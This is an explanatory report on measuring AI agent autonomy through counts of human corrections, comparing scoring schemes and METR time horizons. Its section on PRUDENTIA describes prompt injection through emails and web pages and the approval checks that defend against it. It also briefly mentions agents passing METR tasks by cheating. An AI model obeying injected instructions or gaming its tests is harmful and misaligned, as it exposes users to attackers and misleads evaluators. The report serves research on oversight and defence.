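# Human corrections per task as a measure of AI agent autonomy

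## What counts as a human correction, and what does autonomy mean here?

While an AI agent carries out a long task, such as adding a feature to a computer program, a person may step in to approve an action, answer a question, point out a mistake or stop the work. The number of these interventions is a simple candidate measure of how well the agent manages alone and how much attention its user must give it. Most of the research concerns software work, where the tools log what the person typed and what the agent did.

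How to interpret a count of human corrections depends on which messages were counted and which of several meanings of "autonomy" the reader has in mind. Suppose two agents build the same feature, one with one correction and the other with six. The first agent may well be better, but its single correction could have sent it back to the beginning, while the second agent's six concerned the colour of a button. The second user may have read every line of code while the first read none. Some of the six corrections may also have been changes of mind that no agent could have foreseen.

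### Agents, tool calls, turns and sessions

Researchers have no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. For studies of human help, it is enough to define an agent as an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal a person has set. This is close to software developer Simon Willison's phrasing, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites as compatible with its own definition.

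The loop runs on tool calls. A tool call is a model response that triggers a program, such as one that reads a file, edits it, or runs the tests. The result goes back to the model, which makes the next call, and this repeats until the agent stops.

A turn is one stretch of agent work between two human inputs, and it may contain a single tool call or hundreds. Papers differ on the exact definition. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding sessions, starts a turn at the user's prompt and ends it at the agent's response, so a question from the agent usually falls inside the turn. Anthropic ends the turn when the agent asks the question. *Codified Context* (2026), which follows agents at work in one complex codebase, also counts the steps that agents take among themselves, so each human prompt leads to about six agent turns. A developer who corrects the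 agent after every fourth prompt would be correcting 25% of turns by *SWE-chat*'s definition and about 4% by that of *Codified Context*.

A session is all the turns recorded as one conversation with an agent, and it need not match a task. A developer can fix three bugs in one session or spread one feature over several, and Baumann and colleagues note that several sessions may contribute to a single commit (a saved set of code changes). Corrections per session and corrections per task are therefore different measures. In benchmarks, rules also determine when a session ends. *SWE-Journey* (2026), which uses a language model to play the user, stops the session when every subtask has reached an end state, when the simulated user's confidence falls to zero, or when the user has taken three turns per subtask. The turn limit also caps the number of corrections that can be counted.

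### The kinds of human input

For example, a developer who wants a button that exports a company's invoices to a spreadsheet might give nine kinds of input during the task.

| Kind of input | What it looks like in the example | Evidence of agent error? |
|---|---|---|
| First specification | "Add a button to the invoices page that downloads the list." | No |
| Plan approval | The agent proposes three steps and she replies "go ahead". | No, though a rejected plan may be |
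| Action approval | The agent wants to install a library and she clicks "allow". | No, though a refusal may be |
| Answer to a clarification question | The agent asks whether to include unpaid invoices; she says yes. | No, unless the request or the code already held the answer |
| New requirement | "That works. Now add a date filter." | No |
| Correction | "This file lists customers, not invoices." | Usually |
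| Interruption | She stops the agent while it is editing the login page. | Depends on her reason |
| Takeover | She writes the date formatting herself, then hands the work back. | Depends on her reason |
| Repair after delivery | A week later she fixes a rounding bug in the finished feature. | Usually |

Every row below the first is an intervention, meaning any human input after the first request. A correction is an intervention in which the human says that the agent's work is wrong, incomplete or off track. Pushback is a correction, rejection or failure report ("the button does nothing") that the user sends after the agent's turn has ended, while an interruption stops the agent during its turn. Correction burden is the amount of corrective human input a task needs, measured as a count or as time. These two measures can differ widely because a single correction may take ten seconds to write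 or an afternoon to work out.

Approvals carry the least information about error. A click on "allow" shows that something in the setup required a click. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) scores agents by the number of interventions, where an intervention is a human sign-off on an action that the agent's security policy cannot clear by itself. According to the paper, even an all-knowing agent would typically need some interventions.

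The same holds for facts and preferences that only the user knows. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) makes this distinction in its labels for each step of a coding agent's work. It labels a step "redirect" only when there is concrete evidence that the proposed action may block the task and that guidance could put the agent back on course. If progress depends on information, permission or preferences that the agent does not have, the label is "hard pause". Every other step is labeled "allow", including steps where the agent has made a mistake but is already fixing it. If the user intervenes during such a step, the count goes up by one even though the agent did not need the correction.

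Studies also differ in what they count as a correction. To sort thousands of messages, researchers write a codebook, a set of labelling rules, and have a language model apply it. Baumann and colleagues label a message a correction if it supplies missing context, clears up a misunderstanding, or changes the requirements mid-task. One of their examples is "on second thought, skip the tests". *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), which replays recorded sessions with new agents, uses stricter rules for changes of direction. It counts a change as pushback only if the agent's own work prompted it, and it excludes information that the agent could not have had. Under those rules, the message about skipping the tests would most likely not count.

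Kim and colleagues do, however, count a question as pushback when it casts doubt on a choice the agent made, whereas Baumann and colleagues classify "why did you use a list here?" as not pushback. Because each codebook includes some messages that the other excludes, their rates of pushback are not directly comparable.

Even a message that everyone would call a correction may result from an unclear request. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes underspecified instructions among the causes of trouble between developers and agents. In one of its examples, a developer asked for pagination, meaning pages to click through, and the agent built a list that loads more items as the user scrolls. Either design fit the request. If the agent had asked first, the log would have an answer to a clarification question instead of a correction. The number of interventions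 would be the same, but the agent would probably have wasted less work.

Interruptions and takeovers can be interpreted only if the reasons for them are known. According to Anthropic, people stop its coding agent to correct it or because it is slow, but also because they already have what they need, want to do the next step themselves, or have changed the requirements. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes similar motives among people who use agents on websites. Some step in to repair a wrong click or break a loop. Others discover a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted, only when they see the agent going against it. Still others take control early to prevent a mistake they could not undo, so the agent may not have made an error.

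Errors can also go uncounted. A developer who silently discards the output or fixes the file by hand sends no message, and Tang and colleagues say their method cannot detect such cases. Kim and colleagues list as a limitation that they treat any outcome the user did not object to as accepted. Repairs made after delivery are the least likely to be counted, because the session is over by then.

The count also depends on whose input is included. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) sorts human interventions into types that include clarifying the task, correcting an agent that has gone off track, and restarting a stalled system. But a second agent, the "User Delegator", first intercepts requests for help and resolves the routine ones on the user's behalf. The human count therefore describes the two agents together and doesn't show how much help the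 delegator gave.

On a close reading, two of the agent's six corrections in the earlier example might be changes of mind, one might supply a fact about tax rules that appears nowhere in the code, and one might result from an ambiguous request. The agent would then have two clear errors to the other agent's one, a much smaller gap that a single extra attempt at the task could reverse.

### Three senses of autonomy

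The word "autonomy" has a similar problem. In one sense it means a limit of capability, the hardest task that an agent completes unaided. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measure a task's complexity by the number of distinct steps in its workflow, group tasks by that number, and compute the agent's success rate in each group. The agent's autonomy level is the highest complexity at which its success rate still meets a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 80%, an agent that succeeds on 90% of four-step tasks, 82% of six-step tasks and 60% of eight-step tasks has a level of six. The measurement does not involve human help. It also ignores failures to meet the threshold at lower complexities, so this agent would keep its level of six even if it did poorly on three-step tasks.

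Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use "autonomy" to mean how far developers design an agent to run without its user. They describe five roles for the user and illustrate them all with the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the model, tools and computer fixed.

A user acting as an operator plans and directs the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked. A collaborator shares the work with the agent. She edits its plan, keeps the data analysis for herself, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant leaves the planning and execution to the agent, which asks her which literature to explore further. She can request changes but may be unable to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential step, such as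 a login screen or the final format of the report. An observer receives the finished report, and her only control is an emergency off switch.

Nothing in that sequence makes the agent more capable. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that does well on benchmarks still acts with low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Suppose a coding agent could build the invoice button alone in twelve tool calls, but its settings require permission for each one. The developer clicks "allow" twelve times, and the log shows twelve interventions, even though the agent has made no mistakes and its capability limit in Wang and colleagues' sense has not changed. If she turns on automatic approval and runs the task again, the log shows none. Low capability can also go with high autonomy, since a program that can only do arithmetic may process calculations all day without anyone watching.

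Feng and colleagues suggest that safety evaluators look for the least help an agent needs to succeed. For example, one agent might earn money entirely by itself, while another needs a single approval along the way. A test that counts only unaided success would pass the first and fail the second, although in practice a user who clicks "yes" makes the second about as risky as the first.

In the third sense, autonomy is a property of the deployment, meaning the agent as particular people use it. Anthropic describes autonomy as produced jointly by the model, the user and the product, which is why tests before release cannot fully determine it. The model may stop to ask a question, the product may require approvals by default, and the user may read each request carefully or approve them all without reading. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that where approvals are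 a formality, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than its configured level. To detect this, an auditor would have to check how long reviewers spend on each approval and how often they edit or reject what the agent proposes.

Counting corrections in real sessions measures autonomy in this third sense, but people often want to draw conclusions about the first, the agent's capability. The count also depends on the product's settings and the user's habits, so unless a study holds both steady, a difference in the count could come from any of the three. The count is easier to defend as a measure of the cost of human involvement. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for humans and agents working together, reports the share of steps that humans contribute and treats it as a measure of how intensive and costly their involvement is, not of how well the task went.

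### Guidance at the start and guidance along the way

Human input also differs in when it arrives. Front-loaded guidance comes before or near the start of the work, such as a detailed specification or a plan that the user has reviewed. Continuous steering is spread over the run. Most users mix the two, and some guidance can't be given at the start because the user would have to guess what will happen. Kim and colleagues single out requests that a user makes only if a particular situation arises, for example when a test fails or a review suggests another change.

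Over a series of tasks, however, one intervention can be both a correction and front-loaded guidance. *MatHarness* (2026), which applies agents to materials science research, separates one-time setup work from oversight that recurs with every run. A person who stops an agent from disrupting other people's jobs on shared processors, and then writes a permanent rule against it, has corrected the first run and given front-loaded guidance for all later ones. The paper argues that counting setup and recurring oversight together exaggerates how much ongoing supervision agents need. That is fair as long as later runs resemble the first, but a user who keeps changing the kind of task will have to keep doing setup work.

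A task's correction count can depend on when the developer gives an instruction, even if the instruction is the same. "Export only the paid invoices" is part of the specification if she writes it in her opening request, but an intervention if she writes it after the third turn. Coders then use the codebook to classify the intervention as a correction or a new requirement.

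## How are human interventions turned into a score?

To compare agents, researchers have to reduce a log of approvals, answers and corrections to a number. Lassiter and Bent note that most evaluations of agent autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, but since 2025 several groups have proposed formulas that measure human involvement directly. Anyone who writes such a formula has to decide what counts as one intervention, what to divide the total by, whether some interventions or tasks count more than others, and how to treat failed tasks. Different choices can reverse the ranking of two agents with the same logs.

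Suppose two agents attempt the same five tasks, and their users step in this many times:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 (failed) | 6 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Both agents received six interventions. Agent B completed all five tasks and agent A completed four.

### HITL load and TCR@k

Aashish Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, define two scores in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. HITL (human-in-the-loop) load is the total number of interventions on the tasks an agent completed. Agent A has a load of 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 and agent B has a load of 6. Lower is better, so agent A scores better, but only because the two interventions on the task it failed are not counted.

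TCR@k, short for task completion rate, is the share of tasks that the agent completed with at most k interventions each:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with k or fewer interventions) / (all tasks attempted)

| | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@2 | TCR@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Agent B | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Agent A is the better choice if nobody is available to help, but agent B is better if someone can step in once per task. Failed tasks stay in the denominator, so an agent cannot raise its TCR@k by failing. With no limit on k, the score becomes the ordinary completion rate. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier papers on agent security compared protected agents at k = 0 with unprotected agents that could have unlimited approvals, which overstated how much the protection reduced task completion.

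The two scores come from work on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping an agent will obey them. Many products guard against this by asking the user to approve any consequential action. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, can read files on its own but asks before making other kinds of tool call. Information-flow control is more selective. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and checks every tool call against a policy. Once the agent has read untrusted text, the software treats the agent's later decisions as untrusted too, so a consequential action fails the check and goes to the user. HITL load counts these failed checks.

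No users took part in the experiments. Kolluri and colleagues ran the agents, counted the failed checks, and assumed that a person would have approved the action each time. They counted only completed tasks because this assumption is plausible for a successful run, whereas in a failed run the user would probably have refused some of the actions or stopped the agent. In most of the failed runs, the agent kept attempting actions that failed the check and made no progress, which a person would quickly have noticed. Including those runs would have inflated the count with approvals that no user would have given.

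PRUDENTIA, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built, reduces the user's load partly by changing what it asks for. In their example, a user wants an agent to complete a ten-item to-do list that arrived by email. The email is harmless, but the software labels it untrusted because it came from outside. If the agent reads it as is, each of the ten actions fails the check and the user has to approve them one by one. PRUDENTIA can instead ask the user to endorse the email, which relabels it as trusted. After that single intervention, the agent can carry out all ten items without asking again.

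The load falls from ten to one, but the user's work probably falls by less, because she still has to read ten instructions and judge them together. Measuring minutes of human time would show a smaller saving than the count does. Her one decision also carries more risk. If an attacker had written the seventh instruction and she missed it, she would not get another chance to stop it at a later request.

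PRUDENTIA may also skip the request. In one run, the user asked for a summary of a day's appointments and for a password reset link. The agent only had to display what it found, so it read the untrusted calendar entries and email without an endorsement and finished with no interventions.

### What the experiments found

Kolluri and colleagues tested four agent designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel and general workspace tools. The Basic agent needs approval for every consequential action. Basic-IFC adds information-flow control, so it needs approval only when a check fails. FIDES, an earlier design, also hides untrusted text from the planning model. PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies, so it can plan around them. The figures below are averages over five repetitions.

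| Model | Agent design | Tasks completed | HITL load | TCR@0 | TCR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% | 60.8% |
| o3-mini | PRUDENTIA | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% | 66.1% |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 75.7% | 36.8 | 53.2% | 68.5% |
| o4-mini | PRUDENTIA | 73.2% | 19.2 | 59.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% |
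| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2% | 59.4 | 28.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 7.8 | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 61.4% | 23.8 | 42.5% | 58.4% |

The paper's headline results compare PRUDENTIA with FIDES on the two smaller reasoning models. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA cut HITL load by a factor of 1.9, from 36.8 to 19.2. With o3-mini, it raised TCR@0 by nine percentage points. The gains were larger with GPT-5, where PRUDENTIA's HITL load was less than a fifth of FIDES's and its TCR@0 was almost 16 points higher.

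Results with GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before acting, show how HITL load can mislead. FIDES had by far the lowest load of any design with that model but also completed the fewest tasks. The Basic agent completed 63.1% of tasks with at most one approval each, more than FIDES completed with any number of approvals. FIDES led by 22 points at k = 0 but trailed by more than eight at k = 1, the same reversal as between agents A and B. Dividing the load by the number of completed tasks would not fully correct for this, since the tasks an agent fails may be the ones that would have needed the most approvals.

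The approval rule affects the load. With o3-mini, Basic and Basic-IFC both completed 62.5% of the tasks, but the load was 48.2 under Basic's rule and 32.4 under Basic-IFC's.

The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that use a web browser. Each agent had to post a comment or upvote a post on a simulated copy of GitLab or Reddit while the page contained an attacker's instructions. The Basic agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals on average, depending on the model and site. PRUDENTIA needed none and blocked every attack. Its perfect score is due largely to the choice of tasks, because an agent can upvote a post without reading what anyone wrote on the page. Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES did about as well. The gap was also wider because the Basic agent needed permission for individual clicks and keystrokes. The number of approvals doesn't measure whether an agent finished its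 tasks, and PRUDENTIA's completion rates ranged from 50% to 85%.

Neither score includes the cost of the computing that replaces human approvals. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost about 3.9 US cents per task, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for Basic-IFC. All three costs are small compared with the cost of a minute of a person's work.

A low HITL load is also weak evidence that an agent needs few corrections. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that a passed check can replace human approval only for security purposes, since the software cannot detect invented facts or misunderstood requests. An agent could therefore have a load of zero and still pay the wrong supplier, if the mistake came from trusted data. Approval counts from real deployments can also mislead, because reviewers may approve proposals without examining them. As one check, *Agent Reliability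 Profiles in Financial Services* recommends giving reviewers wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they can do harm.

### Dividing by steps or decisions

HITL load grows with the number of tasks, so it can compare agents only on the same set. A rate avoids this by dividing the interventions by some measure of how much work there was. AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, propose an Autonomy Index:

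Autonomy Index = 1 − (human interventions / total task steps)

In one example, humans step in five times during a financial audit of 50 steps, which gives an index of 0.9. Clarifications, error corrections and approvals all count the same.

The choice of denominator can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose two agents each work on five tasks, and users step in six times with each agent. Agent A takes 10 steps per task and agent B takes 50, so agent A's index is 1 − 6/50 = 0.88 and agent B's is 1 − 6/250 = 0.976. Agent B scores higher because it took five times as many steps. Some of those steps may have been useful checks, but repeatedly opening the same file would raise the score just as much.

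AlShikh and colleagues have independent reviewers split the work into steps according to a shared rubric. This solves the problem if the reviewers split the task itself, before they see what either agent did. Both agents would have the same denominator, and at 10 steps per task both would score 0.88. If the reviewers split each agent's run instead, the agent with the longer run would still have an advantage.

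The index also ignores whether the agent succeeded. An agent that works alone for 40 steps and then gives up scores a perfect 1, so the index means little without the completion rate, which AlShikh and colleagues report separately. They have not yet tried either measure on real agents. They simulated 3,000 tasks, drawing the outcomes from distributions with preset averages, and got index values from 0.85 for a design that relies heavily on tools to 0.93 for a hybrid design. These values illustrate the calculation but don't measure how much help any real agent needs.

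A result from *HAS-Bench* shows the same weakness in agents that did run. Among 30 combinations of model and type of task, with a language model playing the human, Claude Sonnet 4 on research tasks had the lowest share of human steps, at 10.9%. By that measure alone it would be the most autonomous agent in the study, but it passed none of those tasks. It delivered a proposal in 87% of cases, usually settling on its own answer without drawing on the simulated human.

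For agents that run chemistry experiments, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, suggest a narrower rate:

Mandatory human-intervention rate = mandatory human gates / consequential decisions

A gate is a human intervention that the normal workflow cannot continue without. Monitoring, inspection afterwards, emergency stops and limits set at the start do not count as gates. AutoLabs, for example, writes and corrects protocols for laboratory machines, but a person must verify each protocol before the machines run it. Because this verification is a gate, Li and colleagues do not class AutoLabs as autonomous in physical experiments.

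Suppose an agent chooses a compound, a reaction, a solvent and a temperature. A chemist must then approve the protocol before the agent decides to start the run. One required approval divided by five agent decisions gives a rate of 0.2. An evaluator who counts the solvent and temperature as one decision would get 0.25 for the same experiment.

A laboratory can lower the gate rate by removing compulsory approvals, which is useful to know when planning its staffing. But the rate leaves out most corrections. If a chemist voluntarily stops three runs because the agent picked the wrong solvent, the number of gates does not change. Li and colleagues therefore keep autonomy separate from competence, because an agent may have permission to run a whole experiment and still do it unreliably. They suggest also reporting the share of runs in which the agent completes its cycle of action and feedback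 without a gate.

### Weighing different kinds of help

The Autonomy Index gives every intervention the same weight, so a click on "allow" counts as much as an hour of debugging. It does give more weight to longer tasks. Tasks of up to five steps count once, tasks of six to 15 steps count one and a half times, and longer tasks count double. If an agent needs one intervention on a four-step task and one on a 20-step task, its indexes for the two tasks are 0.75 and 0.95. Their plain average is 0.85, and their weighted average is 0.88. Unless the number of interventions rises with task length, the index gives the most weight to the tasks on which a high score is easiest to reach.

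Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, leave the weights to the evaluator. Their Autonomy Score combines two rates:

Autonomy Score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The score is a weighted average of the initiative rate, which is the share of subtasks the agent set for itself, and one minus the consultation rate, which is the share on which it consulted someone. The two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that sets 90% of its subtasks itself and consults someone on 50% scores 0.70, the same as an agent that sets 50% and consults on 10%. If initiative gets a weight of 0.7, the first agent scores 0.78 and the second 0.62. If it gets 0.3, those scores are reversed. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that regulated or safety-critical organisations put more weight on consultation. This lets the score reflect local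 priorities, but organisations can then publish scores that look comparable even though they are based on different weights.

One test of the score used the beer game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another and try to keep costs low. In each of 240 runs, one of the four companies received one of five prompts, which ranged from leaving every decision to the user to never involving the user. The scores ran from 0.33 to 0.97 and were only weakly related to performance. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no clear relationship for the other two companies.

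This is good evidence that a developer can greatly change an autonomy score by rewriting a prompt. It does not show whether consulting a person improves decisions, because the simulated user in the beer game approved every request and offered no advice.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a language model to rate the agent's autonomy from 1 to 5, based on the record of a task. Questions about information that only the user could have don't lower the score, but unnecessary steering does. Any unfinished task gets a 1. If each of agent B's six interventions answered an essential question, it could score 5 on all five tasks. Agent A's failed task would score 1 however little help it had. The rubric separates kinds of help better than a plain count does, but the score depends on which questions the model classes as essential.

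### Finding the least help that is enough

The scores so far describe the help that an agent happened to receive. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" that varies the help deliberately. The evaluator chooses a success threshold and runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user. If the agent reaches the threshold, it gets the highest autonomy level, at which the user only observes. Otherwise, the evaluator runs the tasks again with a user who approves or rejects actions. If the agent still falls short, the user also gives advice and preferences in the next round, and the help keeps increasing until the agent reaches the threshold. The user, who may be a person or another AI model, records what they did, and the evaluator assigns a level from that record.

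The result is the kind of human involvement an agent needs, not the number of interventions. Suppose all the interventions in the two-agent example were approvals, and the agents would have failed those tasks without them. With T at 0.4, agent A passes alone and agent B needs an approver. With T at 0.8, both need an approver. With T at 1, an approver is enough for agent B, but agent A needs more help than it got. Six approvals would give the same level as sixty, so anyone planning a supervisor's time would still need the count.

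HAS-Bench comes close to an assisted evaluation, though it was not designed as one, because it runs the same tasks with different amounts of human participation. On coding tasks, GPT-4.1 passed 39% alone, 52% with the simulated user as an equal partner, and 64% when that user also volunteered relevant information at a fixed point. On research tasks, the figures were 13%, 67% and 70%. With a threshold of 50%, the model needs an equal partner for both kinds of task. Raising the threshold to 60% changes only the coding result, where the model now needs a user who also volunteers information. A reported level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the tasks used.

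The procedure also assumes that more help brings more success, but HAS-Bench contains exceptions. DeepSeek-V3 passed 11 of 100 telecom support tasks alone and 6 with a partner, and GPT-4.1 passed 5 of 31 airline tasks alone and 3 with a partner. These numbers are small and each task was run only once, so the drops could be due to chance, but an evaluator who keeps adding help could go past the point where the agent does best. The procedure can also take many rounds. Feng and colleagues note that placing an agent at the lowest level takes five, and suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there.

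This test is in some tension with Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a design decision. If a developer installs a better model and leaves every rule about consulting the user unchanged, the agent may pass with less help and move up a level. The test therefore measures both design and capability. A safety evaluator may want that, but it makes the test harder to use for checking whether the developer built the agent to consult people.

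The main scores differ on each of the four decisions:

| Score | What it counts | Divided by | Weights | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITL load | Interventions on completed tasks | Nothing | Equal | Left out |
| TCR@k | Tasks completed with at most k interventions | All tasks attempted | Equal | Lower the score |
| Autonomy Index | Clarifications, error corrections and approvals | Task steps | Longer tasks count up to double | Treated like completed ones |
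| Gate rate | Mandatory approvals | Consequential decisions | Equal | No separate treatment |
| Assisted evaluation | Kinds of user involvement | Nothing | Ranked by level | Count against the threshold |

### Scoring autonomy from the code

All of these scores require someone to run the agent, which costs money and can be risky if the agent is able to do harm. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) bases its ratings on the agent's code instead. It rates applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for agents, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions the application can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves humans, and how well people can observe it. The rating for human involvement depends largely on one setting, which tells an agent to seek human input always, never, or only about when to stop.

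Three researchers rated ten applications. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though it fell to 0.30 for ratings of the actions an application can take. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, which means their agents never consult the user.

Reading an agent's code can show whether it can ask for help, but not how often it will. An agent set to "always" might need two approvals on one task and 200 on another. Feng and colleagues similarly object that code inspection misses the interaction between user and agent, and consider it suitable only as a preliminary check. Cihon and colleagues themselves ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions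 require approval, and a plain count of interventions doesn't capture that either.

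## What does a time horizon say about the need for human help?

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent working without help has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent that fails a task alone would presumably have needed help to finish it, so its time horizon should be related to the number of corrections it needs. Under simple assumptions, we can convert one into the other with a line of algebra, but METR's data contradict at least one of those assumptions.

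### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Version 1.1 of the suite has 228 tasks, up from 170 (METR, 2026). Some take a person about a second and others take more than 20 hours. The tasks are self-contained and have precise instructions, and a program can check the result.

The next step is to find out how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the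 length.

METR then connects an AI model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop, and usually launches six separate runs of each task. The resulting agent works alone until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Each run passes or fails. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by cheating, and rescore them.

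Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. In a 2026 note on its statistics, METR gives the formula, which can be rewritten as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each agent. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off around that point. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

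horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon of five hours, but the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0.6. Their 80% horizons are 75 minutes and 30 minutes. On one-hour tasks, the first agent fails about 17% of the time and the second about 28%. A developer who mostly hands out one-hour tasks would have to step in more often with the second agent, although both have the same 50% horizon, which is the figure usually reported.

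### Task length is not running time

The five hours in a five-hour horizon are the time a human expert would need for the task. METR explicitly rejects the common reading that an agent with this horizon can work for five hours by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in 50 minutes. It might also run all night on a harder task and fail.

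A time horizon doesn't measure how long someone can safely leave an agent unsupervised, because METR's agents work alone on every task, including the ones they fail.

The human expert is also a newcomer to the code. METR compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background of a project's regular developers. A change that would take a developer five hours in a program she wrote herself may be a ten-hour task on METR's scale. If she compares her own five hours with the agent's horizon, she'll underestimate the chance that the agent will fail.

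A long task must also be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

### The latest estimates and the 16-hour limit

METR's estimates rose quickly between the summer of 2025 and early 2026:

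| AI model | When METR added it | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is the one quoted in a January interview with METR researcher David Rein on the podcast AXRP (2026). In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

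By November 2026, frontier models had moved well past these figures. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The coverage was prompted by METR's newest update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

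METR needed the longer tasks because version 1.1 was becoming too easy for strong agents. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. METR needs both tasks that an agent passes and tasks that it fails to estimate a 50% horizon. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so a very strong agent passes most of them, and the estimate of where its success rate falls to 50% depends on a handful of tasks or on extrapolation. METR has also had to guess human times more often for long tasks than for short ones, as METR's Ajeya Cotra points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

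The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was already uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the public tasks, the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five machine learning research tasks from a benchmark called RE-Bench accounted for almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

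Two current models with estimates of 20 and 40 hours on the old suite could therefore be equally capable, or the one with the lower estimate could be better. METR has had to use other evidence to compare such models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on its capabilities. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one optimization task and information that Anthropic supplied.

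The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend can therefore be used to predict whether agents will need less help next year, but predicting how much help an agent needs on a particular task depends on the less certain horizon.

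### From a horizon to a number of corrections

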